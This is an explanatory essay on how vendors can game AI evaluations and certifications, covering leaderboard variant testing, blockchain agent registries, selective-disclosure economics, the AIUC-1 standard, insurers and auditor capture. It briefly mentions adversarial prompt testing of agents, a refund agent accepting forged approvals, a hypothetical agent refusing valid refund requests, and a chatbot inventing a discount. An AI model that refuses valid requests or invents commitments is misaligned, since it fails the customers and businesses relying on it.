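In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million of these contests and audited 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let some companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Before Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on a separate one for models that process images. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard and Amazon 7, while the start-up Reka tested one and academic laboratories tested none.

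The organisers removed private contests from the data before publishing it, so nobody could have used it to count these variants. Singh and colleagues instead collected 5,864 contests themselves between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. The method is imperfect because the models' answers about their origin can be wrong, and 14 models could not be matched to any company. Meta was also preparing a major release during those three months, which probably makes Meta look unusual.

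The size of the advantage is less certain. In a simulation of private testing, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from twenty variants in the main text and appendix. Testing more variants can't lower the expected best score in the same simulation, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different set-up. The 50-point figure, which appears with the details of the method, seems safer.

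Luck explains only a small part of even the lower figure. The appendix calculates that after 3,000 votes a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. For N identical variants, it approximates the expected gain from publishing the best score as

6.3 × √(2 ln N)

which is about 14 points for ten variants and 18 for fifty. Most of a 50-point gain would therefore have to come from real differences between variants. This weakens the charge that the scores are illusory, because a company that finds a variant people like better, and then sells that variant, has given its customers something. It is still unfair to a rival who could enter only one model, and Singh and colleagues add that the site did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one customers could use.

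They also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, yet a company that published only the second score would have gained four places. They then submitted two different candidates for the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Two pairs of models are a small sample, but they show that a company could improve its ranking by choosing which score to publish.

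Frequent testing also gives a company more of the test questions. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. This is useful because visitors repeat prompts. Of those from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. The researchers also trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and compared each with a Llama model on hard prompts from the site. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data in its training mixture won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. On a general knowledge benchmark, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. A certifier that lets vendors rehearse on its scenarios should expect something similar, with agents' test scores rising without any improvement in how well they do the job.

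Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that visitors saw its models less often than those of larger rivals. Their interpretation therefore needs checking, but the live scores and the count of variants don't depend much on it. Their enquiries may have helped prompt the policy the organisers published in December 2024, which promised to sample models consistently. In early 2025 the researchers still found that a single Google or OpenAI model could appear in 34% of a day's contests, ten times the maximum for Reka. They want the site to publish every score, including scores for private variants.

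### A registry where the owner picks the validator

Chatbot Arena used the same voters for everyone, but in some schemes for AI agents the vendor also chooses the judge. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a set of registries on Ethereum, a public blockchain, to help people and agents decide which agents to trust. One registry lists agents, another collects feedback from clients, and a third records the verdicts of validators, who may rerun an agent's work or check it with a TEE or a zero-knowledge proof.

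The first draft did not specify who could request a validation. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, requires the request to come from the agent's owner or operator, who names the validator and links to the data it will check. The validator responds with a number from 0 to 100. A buyer who doubts an agent therefore can't use the registry to request an independent check.

The design partly protects against selective reporting. Anyone can list the validation requests on record for an agent, and nobody can delete a hash from the blockchain. However, the vendor can test in private and request validation only when it expects a good result, or abandon an agent's record and register the same software as a new agent. A validator can also respond to one request repeatedly. The contract stores only the latest response and its time, so a buyer who looks only there would see a final score of 96 and miss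 an earlier 40, although the blockchain's event history would contain both. Client feedback has a similar weakness, because a client can leave a rating only if the agent's owner or operator signs an authorisation.

*ERC-8294*, a draft extension, would replace the single validator with a network of independent ones. Its proposers argue that a verdict is worthless if the only validator colludes with the agent. An aggregator would collect the validators' signed responses in a bundle. A commenter asked whether the bundle could show that the aggregator had left out a selected validator's response, and was told that it "proves inclusion only". So the extension adds validators but still lets the aggregator choose which responses to pass on.

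So far, few people seem to rely on these records. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, counted about 34,000 agents on Ethereum's main network between January and June 2026, and about 95% had no recorded client. Owners had registered around 60% of the agents in batches, which suggests new identities are easy to get. Activity appears to be higher on other, cheaper blockchains, so these figures may understate how much people use ERC-8004.

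### Why silence might give vendors away

Economists have a good answer to all these worries, which is that buyers can draw conclusions from what a vendor leaves out. If the refund agent's vendor reports eight families out of ten, a sensible buyer will ask about the other two and assume the worst until the vendor answers. At worst, the agent makes an unauthorised refund in every case in those two families, and its overall rate is

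(8 × 2% + 2 × 100%) ÷ 10 = 21.6%.

The true rate is 7.6%, which is too high for the certificate. But if a buyer assumes the rate is 21.6%, the vendor would do better to publish the true figure.

Grossman and Milgrom each generalised this argument in 1981. Suppose an agent's quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no vendor published anything, buyers would expect 1/2 from everyone, so vendors whose agents were above 1/2 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then expect only 1/4 from a silent vendor, so those above 1/4 would publish too, and the expectation would keep halving. The same holds for any cut-off t above zero, because if only vendors below t are silent, their average quality is t/2, and those between t/2 and t gain by publishing. In the end every vendor publishes, except possibly those whose agents have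 quality 0.

In *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, Lou (2023) lists the assumptions behind this result: vendors can publish at no cost, they can prove what they publish, and buyers know that vendors have the information. Attestation helps with proof. If the other conditions also held, advocates of attestation could reasonably say that a market for agents needs only attested results and sceptical buyers.

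### When buyers don't know which tests exist

The condition about what buyers know fails most easily. A buyer can ask about two missing families only after learning that there are ten. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023), Dye (1985) studied the simplest version of this problem, in which the seller may have no result and can't prove that it has none.

Keep the same range of qualities, but suppose each vendor has a test result with probability 3/4 and no result with probability 1/4. A silent vendor may now be hiding something or may never have run the test. Suppose vendors with results below some cut-off t stay silent. Untested vendors have an average quality of 1/2 and those who hide a result have an average of t/2, so buyers expect a silent vendor to have a quality of

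[1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × t × t/2] ÷ [1/4 + 3/4 × t].

A vendor exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing, which earns t, and silence, which earns this amount. Setting the two equal gives

3t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = 1/3.

Vendors with results below 1/3 therefore stay silent, and nothing buyers do can get them to disclose those results. Half of all vendors are silent, and half of the silent vendors are hiding a result.

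The buyers in this example pay 1/3 for agents that are worth 1/3 on average, but they can't tell the two kinds of silent vendor apart. Both kinds get the same price, although agents from vendors with bad results are worth 1/6 on average and those from untested vendors are worth 1/2, so honest vendors who couldn't afford a test subsidise those who failed one.

If vendors have a result with probability p, the cut-off is

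t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p.

As p approaches 1, the cut-off slowly approaches zero and the earlier result returns. Even if 99% of vendors have a result, those with results below about 0.09 can still hide among the 1% who don't.

A real vendor is more likely to have many results than one or none, and buyers rarely know how many. Gao models a sender with a large set of true observations who can drop any of them before showing the rest to a reader. The reader sees how much data is left but doesn't know how much there was to begin with. In the outcome Gao studies, a sender in a bad position removes just enough unfavourable data to imitate what a better sender would naturally have.

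For instance, suppose good agents succeed in 98% of runs and bad ones in 90%. A vendor with a bad agent runs 1,000 scenarios and gets 900 successes and 100 failures. It deletes 82 of the failures and publishes the other 918 runs, which show a 98% success rate. The 18 remaining failures make the record more convincing than a perfect score would. A buyer can't distinguish it from the complete record of a good agent with 918 runs. The vendor of the bad agent needs only about 9% more runs than the vendor of a good one to publish such a record.

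Buyers who understand this will discount every record of that kind, which hurts vendors with good agents but little data and helps vendors with bad agents but a lot of data. Gao finds that the problem grows with buyers' uncertainty about the amount of data and disappears if they know the exact amount. The number of runs is therefore one of the most useful facts a certificate could contain. The finding is also a reason to consider signed test plans and random draws of tests.

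Limiting which results a vendor can leave out doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Jiang (2022), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a hedge fund that trades with its own money before opening to investors. The fund must show an unbroken record up to the present but can lie about when the record began. A vendor that tests its agent every week could do the same. Suppose its first seven weeks are fail, fail, pass, fail, pass, pass, pass. In Jiang's model, the number that matters is passes minus fails. The last three weeks give a difference of three, and so do the last five, which include a failure. The vendor would publish at least the last five, because a longer record is harder for others to imitate. A record that includes failures may therefore still be incomplete.

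Hidden testing can also change which tests a vendor runs, and on this point the theory gives more support to the optimists. In Lou's example, an assistant professor wants a raise from a dean who thinks there is a 20% chance that his research is good. She will give a small raise if her estimate reaches 40% and a big one if it reaches 80%. If she could see every test he ran, he would choose a lenient one that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. A pass would raise her estimate to exactly 40%.

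The lenient test no longer works when he can test in secret. After passing it, he would privately run a second, conclusive test and show her the result only if it was good. The dean knows this, so the first pass no longer convinces her. His best option is a single strict test that bad research passes only one time in 16. A pass then raises her estimate to 80%, he gets the big raise, and he has no reason to test again. With these numbers he passes 25% of the time, not the 40% stated in the preliminary draft. Because the dean is sceptical, she gets a better test than she would if he tested in the open.

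This is encouraging, but the professor in the example can hide only his later tests. To show one result, he must also show all the earlier ones. A vendor that can discard its first nine attempts and present the tenth as the first does not face this constraint. The example also assumes that the dean is fully sceptical, and real readers may not be.

### Buyers who are not sceptical enough

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, cite experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) and by Farina and colleagues (2026) as evidence that people correct too little for what others leave out. According to Cao and Sun, the findings do not show that people ignore selection altogether.

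A little credulity is enough to stop the worst results from coming out. Return to the case in which every vendor has a result and everyone knows it. Now let half the buyers treat silence as no news and expect the average quality of 1/2, while the other half reason correctly. If vendors below t stay silent, they receive on average

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × t/2.

This equals t when t is 1/3, the same cut-off as when a quarter of vendors had no result. But some buyers now lose money, because the credulous half pay 1/2 for agents worth 1/6 on average.

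Professional buyers and insurers may do better than participants in laboratory experiments, since they see many certificates and can ask for missing results. But they still have to know what to ask for, and a certificate that reads "passed, 2% unauthorised refunds" gives them no reason to suspect that a result for forged approvals is missing. If the certificate listed "forged approvals" with a blank space beside it, the omission would be hard to miss.

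Buyers also cannot count on a vendor's rivals to restore the balance by publishing its failures. Cao and Sun give an example in which a fifth of the observations are 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only the 9s and the other only the 4s. Every number shown is true, but if both advocates get equal space, a reader who takes a simple average gets 6.5, because the rare 9s receive as much weight as the common 4s.

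Cao and Sun show that, given enough data, the average is correct if each observation has a fixed share of the space and an advocate who withholds an observation loses its share. The first advocate would then fill a fifth of its space and the second four-fifths. The refund vendor's eight-family report breaks this rule because it averages over only those eight families, which shifts the weight of the two missing families onto them.

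## The case for certification by markets and insurers

Buyers who can't tell what a vendor left out may do better to rely on someone who loses money when the agent fails. An insurer that would have to cover unauthorised refunds has good reason to ask about forged approvals before it signs the policy.

Supporters of market certification argue that competing private certifiers can match the salaries that technology companies pay testers, and can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature. If buyers learn that a certifier's mark predicts good performance, they will favour products that carry it, which gives the certifier a reason to protect its reputation. If insurers also charge less to cover agents that pass a demanding test, vendors have an incentive to take it. In their view, a government agency would be too slow, and cryptographic proof only confirms the results of tests that someone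 still has to choose well.

### Speed and demand

The supporters' main example is AIUC-1, the agent standard under which UiPath and Fieldguide hold certificates. AIUC launched it in 2025 and, according to Sensiba, updates it every quarter to keep up with new capabilities, research and incidents. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's requirements for a large group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, as Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports. A quarterly standard would go through five revisions during that delay.

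The comparison is a little unfair to the EU. Its rules apply even to companies that oppose them, so far more people have to agree on the wording, whereas AIUC-1 applies only to vendors who sign up. Frequent revision also means that two AIUC-1 certificates can be based on different requirements, so a buyer should ask which version the vendor passed.

There is some evidence of demand for certification. Biometric Update says that buyers, investors and insurers increasingly want outside evidence about AI products. BSI, the British standards body, cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. However, BSI sells such validation. The survey also doesn't show that buyers would pay extra for it or could tell strict validation from lax.

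Competition is easier to see. In October 2026 BSI launched three AI assessments of its own, separate from AIUC-1. One tests a finished language-model application, including the customer's data, prompts and guardrails, for problems such as wrong answers and toxicity. DEKRA, SGS and two TÜV companies, all established testing firms, sell related services. But Biometric Update warns that these services are not interchangeable. One firm may check that a vendor's paperwork is ready while another tests what the product does, and a hurried buyer could easily mistake the first for the second.

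### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), it planned from the start to combine insurance, audits and certification.

The standard has more than 50 controls, or measures that a vendor should have in place, in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. CompliancePoint, a consultancy, gives examples. Under accountability, the vendor keeps logs of the agent's actions and tells users that they are dealing with an AI. Under society, it must "implement or document" guardrails against the use of its agent for cyber-attacks. The "or" matters because, as Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. Zeltser advises buyers to ask what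 testing supports those documents.

AIUC does most of the work itself:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and update the standard | AIUC, with a consortium of security executives and technical contributors |
| Choose the agent and its scope | Vendor |
| Choose the auditor | Vendor, from those that AIUC has accredited |
| Find gaps and help to close them | AIUC, with the vendor |
| Collect evidence and write the report | Auditor |
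| Run the adversarial tests | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Retest every quarter | AIUC |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Sell insurance on certified agents | AIUC |

An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to a guide on the Cloud Security Alliance website. It begins with scoping, where a vendor with several agents would typically start with the riskiest: those that decide most on their own, see the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. This is sensible advice, but a company could instead certify a chatbot that explains its returns policy and delay certifying the agent that handles refunds.

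AIUC's staff then compare the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard, and help the vendor add what is missing. The auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs. AIUC sends the agent adversarial prompts, which are written to make it misbehave, and issues the certificate if the agent meets the standard.

Supporters can argue that the repair stage is useful even if nobody reads the certificate. If AIUC finds that the refund agent accepts forged approvals and the vendor adds a check against the shop's records, customers get a better agent. But AIUC later examines work it helped to plan, which critics count among several conflicts of interest in the scheme.

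The number of tests is harder to pin down than the publicity suggests. Schellman (2026), Fieldguide and Sensiba all speak of "thousands" of adversarial scenarios or prompts. KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, says that its certified agent went through more than 900 technical tests. The two counts may be compatible, since one test can contain several prompts, but a buyer would need to know how many tests there were of each kind. If an agent passes all of n independent tests drawn fairly from its real work, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about

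3 ÷ n

which for 900 tests is 0.33%. If those 900 tests covered nine kinds of risk equally, there would be only 100 of each, and the agent could still fail on any one kind up to 3% of the time. Adversarial tests are harder than ordinary work, so the true rate in service may well be lower, at least until attackers find something the testers didn't think of.

KPMG's agent also shows how narrow a certificate can be. It interviews KPMG's own staff by voice and turns their expertise into written insights, so its certificate implies little about an agent that pays out money. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't remove the risks.

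After the first certificate, AIUC retests the agent every quarter, and the wider audit takes place once a year. Quarterly tests are an advantage over an annual visit because agents change often. But Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should also ask for the latest retest results.

### Who vouches for the auditors

Schellman became the first authorised auditor of AIUC-1 in February 2026. Schellman's announcement also mentions its accreditation by ANAB, a US body that checks certification firms, but this covers ISO 42001, an international standard on how a company manages AI. AIUC is the accrediting body for AIUC-1.

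Sensiba, for example, received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026 and then carried out a "witness audit", in which AIUC watched it assess Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer service. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. Watching an auditor at work is a better check than reading its application, but AIUC decides what counts as a good audit and gains from having more auditors who can bring in clients.

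BSI has a more limited role. According to its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI performs the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies and processes. A buyer who sees BSI's name next to an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore not assume that BSI tried to break the agent.

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security organisation, agreed to let companies display AIUC-1 certification on its public STAR registry. Buyers already use the registry to look up the security controls of cloud services, so the listing makes certified vendors easier to find. The listing isn't an independent assessment of the agents, because the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) relies on AIUC's process and contributed to the standard. The registry shows only vendors that passed, so buyers can't tell from it whether an unlisted vendor failed or was never tested.

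The most significant backer so far is the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants. It governs SOC 2, the report on security controls that many software companies already give customers. In October 2026 it announced a joint certification with AIUC. Accounting Today says this merges the two organisations' examination processes into a single independent review. The partners claim it is the first comprehensive review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The scheme is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy.

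If accountants examine agents under their profession's rules, including the duty to question incomplete test criteria, AIUC-1 would have a check from outside AIUC. How much this helps will depend on whether those rules also cover AIUC's adversarial tests or only the paperwork around them. Merging two reviews mainly saves the vendor time and doesn't in itself change who tests the agent or who pays.

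### Why an insurer would want a hard test

AIUC's founders argue that their insurance business addresses the charge of conflicts of interest, because AIUC bears the losses if it insures a bad agent that it certified.

The refund agent shows how the incentive would work. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 refund requests a year, the average refund is €40, and an insurer covers every unauthorised one. The vendor presents its report on the eight easy families, with a failure rate of 2%. At that rate the insurer would expect to pay

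100,000 × 2% × €40 = €80,000

a year, and might charge €100,000. But if requests come equally from all ten families, the rate is 7.6% and the insurer pays €304,000. It loses €204,000 because it believed the report. A certifier with no insurance business would have kept its fee and perhaps never heard about the forged approvals.

Now suppose it costs €5,000 to test the two missing families, and the insurer thinks there is a probability p that the agent is as bad as this one. If the test would reveal the problem before the insurer sets its price, the test is worth buying when

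p × €204,000 > €5,000

or when p is above about 2.5%. A mild suspicion is enough.

Competition makes it risky for an insurer to skip the test and charge everyone an average price. If half of all agents fail 2% of the time and the other half 7.6%, expected claims average €192,000, so an insurer that doesn't test has to charge at least that. A rival that tests every applicant would spend €10,000 on tests for each good agent it finds, since half of the applicants fail the test. It could cover a good agent for €90,000 and break even. The shops with good agents would switch to the rival, leaving the first insurer with the bad agents, whose expected claims are €304,000 each.

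The price of insurance would also help buyers who know nothing about testing. A shop owner may never think to ask about split claims, but can see that one agent costs three times as much to insure as another.

Insurers also learn from claims. A certifier that stops monitoring an agent after testing it may not discover that customers have started to forge approvals. An insurer receives claims for the resulting losses and can add forged approvals to the next round of tests. Schellman says that AIUC-1's scenarios derive from real incidents, although these need not come from AIUC's own claims.

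Supporters see precedents in older industries. On the GRC Engineer podcast, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Schellman's head of AI discussed Benjamin Franklin, who helped found a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752. The company had a reason to care how houses were built, and it inspected each one before insuring it. Fire insurers could eventually set prices from long records of past fires, but insurers have few past claims for AI agents. The podcast also covered "synthetic loss data", a substitute for records that don't yet exist. If the simulated losses come from the same tests as the certificate, the price won't account for any family of requests missing from those tests.

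The argument also assumes that the insurer bears much of the loss. The insurer would have less reason to test if the policy capped payouts or excluded the worst failures, or if a contract passed the losses to another insurer.

### A small market so far

Customers can already hold companies to what their AI systems tell them. Air Canada, for instance, had to honour a discount its chatbot had invented. Cases like this give businesses a reason to want insurance, and Dattani argues that large companies can't adopt AI until someone has "quantified and managed" the risk.

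A July 2026 report by AIUC with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent", meaning that it falls under conventional policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and serve to sell new products. AIUC sells such a product, so its estimate calls for some caution.

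The estimate is also a problem for AIUC, because an insurer that hasn't noticed a risk won't pay anyone to test for it. If AIUC is right, the incentive that is supposed to make certification honest currently applies to less than a tenth of the exposure. Supporters would reply that the market therefore has a lot of room to grow, and that a few large claims would make insurers notice the risk. That is plausible, but insurers could also respond to such claims by refusing to cover AI at all.

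Both responses are already under way. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings in the US, and found a fragmented market in which some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them and others don't mention them in their policies. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that insurers have added "absolute" AI exclusions to some traditional liability policies. It also describes a new policy from the insurer Cowbell, available from January 2027, for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. The policy is meant to cover losses when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or misdirects a payment, which is close to what a shop with a refund agent would need.

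RAND also identifies five ways in which AI could cause losses to accumulate across several lines of insurance. This complicates the optimistic argument, because insurers prefer risks that strike their customers one at a time. If 500 shops use the same refund agent and a fraudster publishes a forged approval that works, all 500 may file claims in the same week. An insurer with that exposure has even more reason to test the agent well, but it may decide it is safer not to insure the agent.

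### Private regulators with a public licence

Insurers also care only about losses they have to pay for. If the refund agent refuses thousands of small but valid refund requests, most of the customers will give up, nobody will file an insurance claim, and the shop may even save money. A market in certificates could therefore make agents very good at protecting shops without making their customers any better off.

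In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue that governments should require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Their proposal aims to keep the speed of private testers while letting the public decide what those testers should achieve. The government would set the outcomes, license the regulators and check whether they achieve them. The regulators would work out the rules, tests and monitoring, and compete for the companies' business.

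For refund agents, a government might decide that at most 3% of refunds may be unauthorised and at most 1% of valid claims refused. One private regulator might test agents in simulated shops, while another might monitor live transactions. Each vendor would choose a regulator and pay for its service. The government would sample real refund decisions among each regulator's clients, and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients kept missing the targets. Officials would need to be able to tell a valid claim from an invalid one, but would not need to know how to attack a language model.

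Under this scheme, a regulator paid by vendors still has a reason to be lenient, but it can also lose its licence. AIUC-1 has no such check, because no outside authority can remove AIUC from its role.

The scheme works best where failures are frequent and easy to count. With thousands of refunds a week, a lax regulator would be found out quickly. Suppose instead that the harm is a disaster that a lax regulator's clients cause with a probability of 1% a year. The chance that ten years pass without one is

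0.99^10 ≈ 90%

so the government would probably see a clean record for a decade. For such risks it would have to judge the tests themselves, and would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

Fathom, a US non-profit, promotes a voluntary variant. The state would again set the outcomes and license private bodies, which Fathom calls independent verification organisations. A vendor that chooses verification and passes would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm its system causes.

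Legal protection is a strong reason to seek verification, probably stronger than a badge on a website. But it weakens the insurance argument, because if certified vendors win more lawsuits, their insurers pay fewer claims and have less to gain from strict tests. The licensing authority would then have to keep the tests strict instead of the insurer.

### Two Californian bills and a White House accord

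California's SB 813 shows how legislators could turn the idea into law. Under the bill's March 2025 text, the state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would propose its tests in a plan for assessing and reducing risks, and the Attorney General would decide whether the plan is good enough. The Attorney General could revoke a designation if the body stopped following its plan, lost its independence from the AI industry, or used methods that had become obsolete.

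That version covers AI applications as well as models, so an agent sold as a product could qualify. In return, the developer would get a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. This would matter a lot to a company whose agent controls machinery, but probably not to the refund agent's vendor, because a shop that pays out too many refunds loses money but suffers neither kind of harm.

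AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out the audits it covers, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Such a register would help buyers check who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, but it would not specify which families of refund requests the auditor should test.

President Trump signed the White House accord of September 2026 with executives of the largest AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI). According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, so a signatory that hired a friendly auditor or agreed on a narrow set of tests would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. A vendor that builds a refund agent on one of these companies' models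 is not a party to the accord.

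## The case that certifiers paid by vendors will be captured

Under AIUC-1, and under Fathom's proposal for licensed verifiers, the vendor chooses and pays whoever examines its agent. Critics expect this arrangement, known as vendor-pays, to end in capture, where a certifier comes to serve the vendors that pay it at the expense of the buyers, insurers and regulators that rely on its certificates. Their argument is mostly about which auditors vendors hire again, so it doesn't assume that auditors are unusually dishonest.

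### How the lenient auditor wins

Suppose two firms offer to audit the refund agent for €20,000 a year. The first would include forged approvals and split claims in its tests and report a failure rate of 7.6%, over the 5% limit. The second would accept the vendor's list of eight request families and report 2%. The vendor needs the certificate to sell its agent, so it hires the second firm. If it hires the first by mistake, it can switch the following year. The strict firm then loses €20,000 a year, and other vendors hear about it. After a while, most of the surviving firms resemble the second, even if no auditor lowered its standards.

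The harm comes later and falls on other people. A shop that handles 100,000 refund requests a year, at €40 each, would lose about €224,000 more per year than the second firm's report implied. By then the auditor has collected its fee, and it pays nothing unless somebody sues.

Some vendors do want a strict auditor. A company whose agent resists forged approvals would like buyers to know that, and a certificate from a lenient auditor can't show it. But a strict audit helps the company only if buyers can distinguish strict auditors from lenient ones, which is difficult when clients of both display the same certificate.

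Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 audit firms already compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened SOC 2's credibility. He expects the same pressure to affect how closely AIUC-1 auditors examine a vendor's evidence.

### Nobody has to lie

An auditor who wants to keep a client can usually manage it without a false statement. For the refund agent, it could accept a scope that covers only "common refund requests", which leaves out both hard families. Or it could test all ten families and write forgeries that are easy to spot, such as an approval from a manager who doesn't exist. If easier scenarios bring the failure rate in the two hard families down from 30% to 5%, the overall rate is

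(8 × 2% + 2 × 5%) ÷ 10 = 2.6%

and the agent passes.

The auditor could defend either decision, because most refund requests are of common kinds and nobody has settled how convincing a forgery should be. The accountants' duty to question incomplete criteria would help with the narrow scope, but less with the easy forgeries, because the test plan does include forged approvals.

This also makes capture hard to prove, because an outsider would have to show that the auditor would have written harder scenarios for a client it didn't mind losing. Even the auditor may not know whether it would have, if its staff have learned over the years which findings lead to long arguments with clients.

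### Three honest auditors

Certificates can be biased even if every auditor is honest and works equally hard for every client. Skreta and Veldkamp showed this in 2009 with a model of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely an investment is to default. In the model, each agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and the asset's issuer shops around among the agencies.

Suppose three auditors examine the refund agent, whose true failure rate is 7.6%. Each invents its own simulated customers, who vary in how devious they are, so each auditor is equally likely to find a rate of 4.6%, 7.6% or 10.6%. These findings are right on average, so no auditor is biased. The vendor asks all three for a preliminary finding, then pays for and publishes only the lowest.

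If the auditors' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds 4.6% is

1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27 ≈ 70%.

The lowest finding is 7.6% with probability 7/27 and 10.6% with probability 1/27, so the published rate is on average

(19 × 4.6% + 7 × 7.6% + 1 × 10.6%) ÷ 27 = 5.6%

which is two points too low.

| Auditors approached | Chance of a finding below 5% | Average of the lowest finding |
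|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 56% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 70% | 5.6% |

The size of the bias depends on how much honest auditors disagree. If their errors were one point instead of three, the lowest of three findings would average 6.9% and the agent could never pass.

Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain the timing of the ratings failures exposed by the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s without an obvious upward bias, so payment alone can't explain why one appeared in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp point to the increasing complexity of the assets. Agencies roughly agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them. They disagree more about a complicated bundle of mortgages, which gives the issuer more reason to shop for the best rating.

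The same could happen with AI agents. Two auditors will probably reach similar conclusions about a chatbot that explains a returns policy, but may differ widely about an agent that reads email, browses the web and moves money. If so, vendors will gain more from shopping for a favorable auditor as agents take on harder work, even if auditors remain just as honest.

If buyers knew that a vendor had approached three auditors, they could add two points to the published rate. Otherwise they have to guess, and any correction would penalise a vendor that hired one auditor and published whatever it found, which gives that vendor a reason to shop around for auditors too.

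### When a false pass pays

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010; final version in the Journal of Finance, 2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro drop the assumption that rating agencies are honest. In their model, the agency tells the issuer which rating it proposes, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so no issuer pays for a bad rating. The agency's only reason to propose one is to protect its reputation, because investors will ignore its future ratings if an investment defaults and they find out that the agency knew it was bad. The model assumes that a default always reveals a lie, which Bolton and colleagues admit is somewhat extreme.

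Some investors in the model are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives, while others are trusting and take ratings at face value. Trusting investors need not be foolish. For example, a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on how the investments perform has little reason to check a rating.

The model applies fairly easily to the refund agent. Suppose 100 shops each run two websites. A shop that knows nothing about the agent will pay €1,000 to use it on one site. A trusting shop that sees a certificate will use the agent on both sites and pay €1,500 for each. The certifier has tested the agent and found that it is bad.

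With no certificate, the vendor earns €100,000. With a false pass, it can raise the price to €1,500 and sell only to the trusting shops, because the sophisticated ones realise that this certifier would pass anyone. If α is the share of shops that are trusting, the vendor now earns α × €300,000, so the most it would pay for the false pass is

α × €300,000 − €100,000.

The certifier weighs this fee against the risk of exposure. Suppose a finding that an agent is bad is correct 90% of the time, and a bad agent fails conspicuously half the time. The chance of exposure is then 45%. If exposure would cost the certifier €200,000 in future profits, the expected cost is €90,000, and the false pass pays when

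α × €300,000 − €100,000 > €90,000

or when more than about 63% of shops are trusting. If the certifier expects only €80,000 in future profits, perhaps because a boom in AI agents is ending, the threshold drops to about 45%.

More accurate tests don't clearly reduce the risk of capture. They make a certificate more valuable to buyers who trust it, which raises the fee a certifier can charge for a false pass, but they also make it more likely that a falsely certified agent will fail and expose the certifier.

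Competition doesn't clearly help either. In the model, one honest agency does more good than two that compete, because an issuer with one good report and one bad report can publish the good one and hide the bad one. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, and they would do more good if the issuer had to buy a rating from both and could no longer hide the worse one.

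Bolton and colleagues also consider an issuer that gets a bad rating and then restructures the investment, keeping the riskiest part and selling the rest. The issuer reduces the risk only enough to earn the good rating. A vendor whose agent fails could similarly restrict it to refunds under €50 and have that version certified. The investor does receive the safer part, but a shop could receive the unrestricted agent if the vendor sells both versions under one name.

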